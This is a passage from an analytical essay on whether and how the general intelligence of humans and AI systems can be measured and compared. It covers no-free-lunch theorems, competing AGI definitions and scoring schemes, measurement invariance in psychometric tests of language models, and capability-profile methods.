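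Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's values among the possible options always gives a problem that is also in the set. The set of real landscapes, where the problem is to find the highest point, isn't closed in this way, because shuffling the heights among all the points would give a jumble of spikes that looked nothing like a landscape. On a real landscape, a climber who keeps walking uphill does better than one who jumps about at random. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

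Nearly all possible problems are close to pure noise. Fewer than one in a thousand of the left-right sequences lasting 100 days have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) therefore proposes giving equal weight to computer programs instead of to the problems they produce, which favours problems with some structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that with weights of this kind, some learning methods are better than others on average. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence similarly gives more weight to simple environments.

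Any such weighting needs a justification too. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports Wolpert's argument that the uniform weighting is not an odd special case, because for every weighting that favours one method over another, there is one that favours the second over the first. The paper argues that anyone who replaces the uniform weighting should give a reason, but adds that it is fair to demand a reason for any weighting, including the uniform one.

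For practical purposes, experience gives us a good reason not to weight all possible problems equally. Drawers, landscapes and languages are full of regularities, and *What are the no free lunch theorems* points out that an AI system has to perform well only in our universe. But knowing exactly how often each problem comes up wouldn't settle how much it matters. People look for scissors much more often than they design vaccines, but that doesn't make finding scissors more important. The theorems rule out one supposedly neutral choice of weights but don't determine which weights to use instead.

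Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that an AI could escape the theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This seems to be a mistake, because a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, and over all possible problems it would make bad choices as often as good ones.

### LeCun and Hassabis

No free lunch also came up in a public argument in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible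 moves in memory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

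LeCun and his co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards.

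LeCun gave a more striking example in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This reordering is the shuffling in Igel and Toussaint's condition. Human vision relies on neighbouring points in a scene being related, and it would fail in a world where they weren't.

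Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is fairly weak, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. His chess example is more convincing, because chess is one of many things people have learned that evolution never prepared them for, along with flying aeroplanes and proving theorems. LeCun can reply that we notice only the tasks we can understand, so any list we make will overstate how general our intelligence is. Both could be right, because they disagree mainly about which tasks belong in the matrix. People might handle a tiny share of all possible problems but a large share of the problems anyone has a reason to solve.

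Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an AI can't be good at everything, because if it divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none. But this assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with the others. It also assumes that the AI divides its energy equally, when it could concentrate on the tasks with the most weight.

"AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" proposes replacing the goal of general intelligence with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. It favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, since testing everything the system can do would need an endless list of benchmarks. The goal is sensible, but deciding which tasks are important is still a way of weighting them. Measuring speed doesn't remove the problem, because combining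 a system's learning speeds on different tasks into one score also requires weights.

### Ten domains with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take human abilities as their columns. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten domains based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model and give each a weight of 10%, so that the total rewards breadth. They found these scores for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

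| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If storing and retrieving long-term memories were one domain, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5's total would be about 61% and GPT-4's about 28%. Adding physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out, would presumably lower both totals.

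The weights within domains are unequal and sometimes odd. Finding the rule behind a pattern is worth 4% of the total. Planning is worth only 1%, the same as moving a pointer quickly and accurately, though almost anyone would say planning matters more to intelligence.

These choices affect the percentages but not the definition itself. A system has to get full marks in every domain to reach 100%, and it does so under any set of positive weights. Superhuman mathematics earns no extra credit. So the definition is close to a dominance test against a well-educated adult, and its verdict depends on which abilities are on the list and how high the pass mark is. The figure of 57% is much more arbitrary, and "more than halfway to AGI" would be a poor way to read it. (Whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines is a separate problem.)

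Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on human abilities can't be called general and is too narrow a goal for AI. Their complaint about the word "general" is fair, but Hendrycks and colleagues are clear that they are describing human-level AI.

A different list can change the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet did not, and under an economic definition the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person selected and scored all the definitions, so the details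 are open to dispute. But he is right that whoever sets the official definition gains some power, since regulation, contracts and company valuations may depend on when AGI has arrived.

### Penalising uneven profiles

Fourati accepts the ten domains but objects to averaging them, because an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Mental abilities depend on one another, he argues, so a system with no long-term memory has a bottleneck that no amount of mathematical skill can remove. He replaces the average with a family of generalised means:

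$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s is the score in each of n domains, and the exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

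A profile of 50 and 50 has the same ordinary average, 50, as a profile of 90 and 10. The even profile's generalized mean is 50 for every exponent p, but the uneven profile has a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

The same change reorders the small fictional table:

| | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 63 | 60.3 | 57.8 |
| Ben | 63 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
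| AI assistant | 64 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Chess engine | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant falls from first to third because it is very poor at finding things in Ana's house. Ben moves into first place, although the columns and their weights have not changed.

Fourati's final score is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. Fourati also rescored the domains. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% with a geometric mean that keeps the original weights, and to about 5% with one that weights the parts equally. This is mainly because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback.

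A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor that is in effect a millionth of the human standard. The results depend heavily on this floor, yet nobody can measure an ability precisely enough to tell a millionth of human level from a hundredth. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, and its final score about 36% instead of 24%.

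Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its coherence score would jump from 24% to about 55%. That jump is hard to justify, because GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, reading and writing without being able to store memories. Its lack of memory can't have been holding back everything else it did as much as the formula implies.

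Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is very weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on such different scales to match.

The choice of p can also change how real models rank. On the 17 benchmarks in Fourati's table, GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 versus 56.5) but a much lower harmonic mean (10.8 versus 16.8), largely because it scored only 3.5% on a test of reading computer screens. That score matters to someone who wants a system to operate a computer, but not to someone who wants help with physics. Fourati says no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting several.

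### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

If intelligence has many dimensions, there will often be no answer to which of two agents is smarter. But an agent that is better than another on every dimension is smarter however the dimensions are weighted. In that case "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning, so Kevin Kelly was wrong to infer from the many dimensions of intelligence that the phrase is meaningless.

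*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on the Substack newsletter AGI Friday, makes the point with a parody called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. Size also has many dimensions, such as height, weight and volume, with no agreed way to combine them. By Kelly's reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, yet a crane obviously is.

Dominance over humans may still be too strict a requirement. A machine that had never been inside Ana's house would do worse than her at some tasks there, however brilliant it was. Chimpanzees may similarly be better than people at a few specific mental tasks, but the post argues that this stopped mattering long ago, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. An AI could likewise be smarter than us in every way that matters and still lose at something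 trivial. Yampolskiy thinks an AI needs to be superior in only a few strategic areas to be dangerous.

People still have to choose which tasks count toward "every way that matters", but they don't need to agree on exact weights. In the fictional table, Ben beats the chess engine whenever chess gets less than about 47% of the weight, so calling Ben smarter requires only the modest assumption that chess isn't nearly half of intelligence. This also limits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale, because their rival models will disagree much more about close cases, such as Ana and Ben, than about Ben and the engine.

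*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues, in reply to Kelly's argument from engineering trade-offs, that the trade-offs limiting human minds need not limit machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, but a company can add computing power by building another data centre.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the argument in the AGI Friday post, still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and really are bad for them. They will learn to avoid many of their weak points, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room, but a system attempting something really big will run into tasks it is very bad at. He thinks disaster would still be possible but would look stranger. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a lead on most tasks guarantees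 success, but it doesn't show that the lead would be meaningless.

Arguments about rapid AI progress also often use a single scale. The AGI Friday post describes one on which the whole human range, from village idiot to genius, is a narrow band that AI might pass through before anyone noticed. Readers objected that AI is already far above us at some things and far below us at others. But we can restate the argument for each ability separately. The human range may be narrow in arithmetic, in planning and in persuasion, and AI can pass through each range at a different time.

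The restated argument is weaker in that it gives less reason to expect a sudden moment when AI overtakes us in general. On a single scale, AI would pass us once, but with many abilities, it may pass us at chess decades before it passes us at housework. A sudden change would need some link between the abilities, such as skill at AI research that speeds up progress in all the others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom for using three different ideas of intelligence: performing most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. Restating the argument ability by ability makes it easier to see which idea each step relies on.

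### Armstrong's three abilities

Even if an AI could be the best at everything, its builders might get more from a specialist. Stuart Armstrong explores this in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* by imagining minds with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. He supposes that three different profiles cost the same to build. He takes a mind's power to be the product of its three scores, so one very low score greatly reduces it.

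| Profile | Power (product) | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 15 | 10 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 36.7 | 7.3 |

None of the three dominates another. The specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. With the harmonic mean, which penalises weakness more, the specialist comes last. So the best mind to build depends on how far a strength can compensate for a weakness, which Fourati's exponent controls.

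Armstrong invented the figures for how hard each AI is to build, too. He suggests that they might be realistic if high social ability were fairly easy to build but hard to combine with anything else, or if an AI could improve itself more easily in a narrow area. He also has to assume that specialists don't combine well. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than the social specialist had alone. If the two combined perfectly, they would make (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

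Armstrong concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. He still thinks general intelligence is possible and is the greatest worry. In the comments he gives an advantage of generality that his model leaves out: a general intelligence can look for another approach when its first one fails, while a narrow intelligence can try only one.

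Another commenter points out that even a purely narrow system gains the abilities it lacks when a person uses it. If Ana plays with the chess engine's help, she scores 100 at chess and keeps her other four scores. Together they dominate either one alone, and their average of 75 is well above the assistant's.

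## Whether human and machine profiles can be compared

In the fictional table, the AI assistant scored 95 for mental arithmetic and Ana scored 50. To conclude that the assistant is better at arithmetic, we need to know that the two did the same task under the same conditions, and that a score means the same thing for both.

The same question can be a different task for a person and a language model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), points out that people take in text through sight or touch, while a language model receives it directly as units of text. This makes a reading test easier for the model in one way, because the model never has to pick out letters on a page. But converting text into units loses some detail, which can make spelling harder.

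The terms of a comparison include time, tools, cost and earlier experience. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. In their example, a history test taken by a system that can search the internet measures how well the system searches instead of what it remembers. Giving people a search engine too would make the comparison fair, but the test would still measure skill at searching.

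The meaning of the score is the hardest of the three to check. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

We can find out whether a person or a machine gets more sums right by giving both the same task under the same conditions. But we also need to know what the scores mean if we want to use them to infer something else, such as which of the two would be better at planning a budget.

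### Measurement invariance

Suppose Ana and the AI assistant both score 82 in a law exam. People who do well in law exams can usually also do other things, such as finding the legal problem in a client's rambling story. An employer who hires Ana because of her score is relying on her having these other skills, but can't assume that the assistant has them too.

Sühr and colleagues write an agent's score on question i as:

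$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

This is Spearman's factor model with a starting level, α, added. Here ξ is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, and ε is noise. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. In symbols:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

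F is the distribution of scores, g is the group and y is ability. Scores must be distributed in the same way among agents with the same ability, whichever group they belong to.

We can apply this to the law exam by treating the whole exam as one question and measuring legal competence, ξ, from 0 to 100. If people score 10 + 0.9ξ on average, we would estimate Ana's competence at 80 from her score of 82. Language models have read thousands of old exam papers, so they might score 70 + 0.2ξ on average, and we would estimate the assistant's competence at 60 from the same score. The exam also measures competence much less precisely for models. Two lucky marks would raise our estimate of Ana's competence by about 2 points and our estimate of the assistant's by 10.

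If α differed between the groups but λ did not, the test would have a weaker property, metric invariance. A gap of nine marks within either group would then mean a gap of ten points in competence. We could compare people with each other and models with each other, but not Ana with the assistant.

Researchers can check for invariance by fitting the equation separately to people's and models' answers. If α or λ differs, either the test is flawed or the ability works differently in the two groups.

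Someone who accepts the identity claim doesn't believe in a hidden ξ, but can describe the same problem in terms of columns. Ana's exam score is a good guide to the rest of her row, but the assistant's is a poor guide to its other scores. Even if every score in the matrix is correct, it is a mistake to fill in a machine's missing scores using correlations found in people.

### Language models taking human tests

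Personality questionnaires have produced some clear failures of invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models a questionnaire about five broad traits. The models tended to agree even with statements that contradicted one another, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits as people's do. They could still score well on a standard measure of consistency, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed these problems.

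Comparing averages can also hide a model's tendency to agree with every statement. Suppose a model gives 5 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scorer reverses the second answer, so the model gets 5 and 1, an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages in one large sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so such a model can look like a typical person.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlated negatively with it. Results can also depend on the language of the test. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) used eight languages and found that scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 subcategories.

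*MindShift* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that the MMPI, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess personality and mental health, is valid for language models. It used prompts to give models a bias for or against a trait. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time for strong positive biases and 95–97% for negative ones. But an actor playing a depressed man could shift his answers just as reliably, so the result mainly shows that the models understand the questions, and Jung and colleagues' comparison with behaviour is the better test of validity.

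These failures don't carry over directly to intelligence tests. A model can complete a personality questionnaire by agreeing with every self-description, but it can't solve a pattern puzzle that way because the puzzle has a right answer.

The evidence on intelligence tests is less direct. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave models 140 picture puzzles and 200 text puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic test of fluid ability. It argues that both versions measure the same ability, because fluid ability by definition doesn't depend on the medium. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a particular puzzle measures fluid ability in a particular test-taker. A model might fail the picture version because it misreads shapes, or solve the text version with a trick that wouldn't work elsewhere. To support the argument, researchers would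 need to show that models that do well on these puzzles also do well on other unfamiliar problems.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) overstates the problem when it claims that intelligence tests have no validity for machines. Its reason is that the training data include many similar tests and the material that test designers drew on. But a program generated the text puzzles, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, though they may have practised the format. Models' scores on different benchmarks also correlate, so a model's score on a reasoning test probably helps predict its other scores.

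Giving a model an IQ is harder to defend than reporting its raw score. An IQ of 100 means that someone did about as well on the test as the average person, and psychologists care about IQ because of what it predicts about people. Without evidence that IQ predicts similar things about models, a model's IQ of 130 shows only how it did on the test.

### Whether context rules out comparison

Barack and Jaegle have a more radical objection, which follows from their view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare an agent to part of an electric circuit. Just as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only together, an agent can't perform its task without suitable surroundings.

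One objection is that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle reply that we should leave out anything the agent needs for all kinds of task, as people need oxygen, and include what it needs for a particular kind, such as a notebook for finding the way. But language helps people with nearly everything, so this rule seems to leave it out, although Barack and Jaegle count it as part of a person's context.

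They conclude that intelligence is context-bound, because it can't be separated from the surroundings in which the agent acts. They also conclude that it is task-particular, because a new context often means a new task, and incommensurable, because any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context.

They illustrate this with Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who makes tool parts in the year 3000 by pressing buttons. George's tools are far better, but Fred outperformed his rivals at something very difficult. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, as George would on a test of foraging and bargaining. Raising both from birth in George's world might not settle the comparison either, because Fred succeeded partly by coming from the right family and being able to obey a master for years, which might not help him there.

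The example shows that performance depends on context, but it doesn't show that comparison is impossible. A car's fuel consumption depends on its speed, load and the hills, but we can still compare two cars by driving them along the same route. Barack and Jaegle accept comparisons of this kind. They call the man in Manhattan more intelligent with his notebook than without it, if we have a measure of how well he navigates. So their conclusion is more modest than it sounds, and mostly requires people to state the context.

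Someone still has to choose that context, and the choice may decide who does better. The purpose of the comparison often determines which context to use. A factory owner who needs someone to press the buttons tomorrow should test Fred and George on the buttons. If she plans to train the new worker for ten years, she should test how well they learn. Neither test would show who is more intelligent in general, and Barack and Jaegle are right to doubt that this question has an answer.

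Barack and Jaegle also infer that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. They argue that even if a system were better than the smartest person at every task people now do, it would become part of people's context and change what people could do. That may be true, but researchers could still test the system against people who weren't using it.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

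Burnell and colleagues propose a way to set the tasks and terms in advance. They divide human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

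The method has three stages. Researchers first test an AI system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, keeping the tasks secret and having outsiders check them. Then a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's profile.

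Scoring each skill by the percentage of people outperformed solves a problem in the small table, where ten points for chess might not be worth the same as ten points for arithmetic. If the assistant outperforms 90% of people at reasoning and 40% at attention, then it is better at reasoning, relative to people. But these scores don't show how large the differences in performance are. A calculator slightly faster than the fastest person and one a million times faster would both outperform 100% of people.

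Burnell and colleagues' three profiles are hypothetical, so the method has no record of success or failure yet. The researchers say existing tests have large gaps for four of the ten faculties, namely metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also acknowledge that a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. A human baseline doesn't remove this problem, because a system could outperform 90% of people on an attention task and still lack much of what makes the task a good measure of attention in people.

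They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users will rely on. They admit the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Placing tasks and systems on the same scales

A percentile gives a system's position among people, but neither a percentile nor an average score shows which tasks the system will fail. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but we can't use that figure alone to distinguish the easy problems it will solve from the hard ones it won't. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to solve this by rating what each question demands.

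Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 sets of rating instructions, each with a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. In one of their examples, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers checked how well the model's ratings agreed with people's.

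They then plotted how often each AI system succeeded at each level of demand and used the curves to estimate its abilities. Suppose a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the system to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2, an explanation we couldn't get from an average score.

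Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because test designers can make a test harder by adding work, without requiring more ability. For example, a system that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also rate how hard each answer is to guess.

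Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models from three families. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people. The ratings also helped them predict whether a model would get a particular question right, more accurately than methods that didn't use the ratings. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where an employer or a regulator would most need accurate predictions.

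The general factor found in a group of models can change when someone adds other models. A question's demands stay the same whoever takes the test, so these scales avoid that problem. But the instructions describe demands in terms that people understand, and comparing people with machines this way means assuming that a level 4 puzzle is equally demanding for both. The study doesn't test this assumption, because all 15 subjects were language models.

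### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply this method to workplace tasks. They compare it to the high jump, where we can predict how an athlete will do at any height if we know that she can clear two metres, but not if we know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts.

Two language models rated 19,535 questions for 18 capabilities. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of these because the raters didn't agree, and merged the rest into eight dimensions. They then profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI:

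| Dimension | Success on questions that require it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (knowing that unseen objects still exist) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

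The estimated levels differ greatly even though the success rates are mostly similar. Most questions require several capabilities at once, so Prunty and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate which one caused the failures. The levels therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The 5.59 for semantic memory is also partly an extrapolation, since no question required level 5 of any dimension.

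To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents whose true levels they knew. The correlation between true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight dimensions. But the researchers used the same statistical model to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the check shows only that the method works if its assumptions are right.

A second result of the simulation matters more for comparing people with machines. The statistical model includes a starting level, much like the α in the law exam. When Prunty and colleagues estimated one starting level for all the agents, they recovered the agents' overall levels almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). When they estimated a separate one for each agent, the correlation fell to 0.12. Their accuracy in ordering pairs of agents by suitability for work fell from 90% to 53%, close to the 50% expected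 from guessing. They recovered the shapes of the profiles equally well either way.

Giving Ana and the AI assistant the same starting level would come close to assuming measurement invariance. Without that assumption, the method might still show that Ana is better at planning than at recalling facts and that the opposite is true of the assistant, but it couldn't show which of them was better overall.

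To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six areas of work. Each chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it relied on most. The systems' levels, weighted by these points, gave a suitability score for 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every one. The order of the systems hardly changed between activities, because nearly all of them relied on planning, memory and language. (The OpenAI models were small ones, such as GPT-5-nano, so this doesn't show which company's best model is more suitable.)

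The suitability scores can't be read as chances of success, because employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the job demanded, and Prunty and colleagues haven't yet compared the scores with how well the systems do the work. The ratings also describe how people do a job. Programmers rely on planning and practised routines, but an AI system may write good code in some other way. Prunty and colleagues suggest profiling human workers with a selection of the same questions, but they haven't done so.

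### Equal scores and different failures

A person and a machine that succeed equally often may still fail in very different ways. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess positions, each with checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces move, but would have checked that the app did its job.

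Mineault and colleagues call such mistakes "alien" and argue that they matter because people can't anticipate them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean something similar by "strange intelligence". Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix the chess app. They also use the ARC puzzles as evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar rules, but GPT-6 Astra's results have since weakened that evidence considerably.

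Their analysis of long tasks is less likely to date. It uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Mineault and colleagues divide the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the answer is about 0.32. It is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards and about 0.04 for people. They describe success at tasks of length t with a curve equivalent to:

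$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/t_{50})^k}$$

Here t₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The exponent k is 1 if the risk is constant, about 0.7 for the models and about 0.35 for people. Suppose three agents all succeed half the time at ten-hour tasks. The formula then gives:

| | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recent models | 87% | 50% | 3% |
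| People | 73% | 50% | 21% |

A matrix whose only column is ten-hour tasks would show the model and the person as tied, even though the model would be the better choice for short tasks and the person for very long ones.

Mineault and colleagues think that people succeed at longer tasks because they notice their mistakes and change their approach. This is plausible, but the curve is weak evidence for it. If the human figures combine skilled and unskilled people, the unskilled will fail many short tasks and the skilled will still complete some long ones. The curve would then have the same shape even if nobody recovered from a mistake.

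Even a closer match to people's choices wouldn't show that a machine thinks as they do. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices well, and its developers see it as a candidate for a unified theory of human thought. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried other language models on one standard experiment. Some matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with no special training on the experiment and only a description of how it worked. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer that a machine has a human competence because it gives the same answers as people. Their result shows that a close match is easier to achieve than it seemed, but it doesn't prove that Centaur works differently from people.

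The reporting claim still holds, because a matrix can record what agents do without explaining how they do it. A matrix will be more useful if it also records the kinds of mistakes they make. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less accurate system can be the better choice if its failures follow a pattern. For example, if a system gets 90% of a company's letters right and fails only on those containing tables, someone can check just those letters. They would have to check every letter from a system that gets 95% right but fails unpredictably.

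### Evolution and pretraining as experience

A fair comparison should take account of earlier experience. People already have what evolution has given them, and language models have already been pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection.

Mineault and colleagues note that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours, whereas current models need retraining on massive datasets to take in new information. But that figure excludes the years in which the teenager learned to see, move and judge distances, and the evolution that made this learning possible. Pretraining is hard to place in this comparison because it produces the system that will later learn, as evolution does, but also supplies a great many facts, as school does.

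Chollet's measure of learning efficiency counts all of this as priors, P, wherever it came from. In the earlier card game, Ana scored 0.5. Suppose the AI assistant learns the same game from half as much new experience (an E of 0.4 instead of 0.8). If we assume that it also started with 20% of the solution, the generalisation difficulty is again 0.5 and it wins easily:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.2+0.4} \approx 0.83$$

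But suppose it had read about so many card games that it started with 60%. Its generalisation difficulty can then be at most 0.4, and Ana wins:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6+0.4} = 0.4$$

The result depends on how much of a skill the learner already has at the start, which nobody knows how to measure. We can't say what share of driving a newborn baby already has, or what share of a card game a pretrained model has. We can compare how much practice a person and a model need from where they are now, which is what matters to someone deciding which of them to train. But we can't yet compare how efficiently they have used all their past experience.

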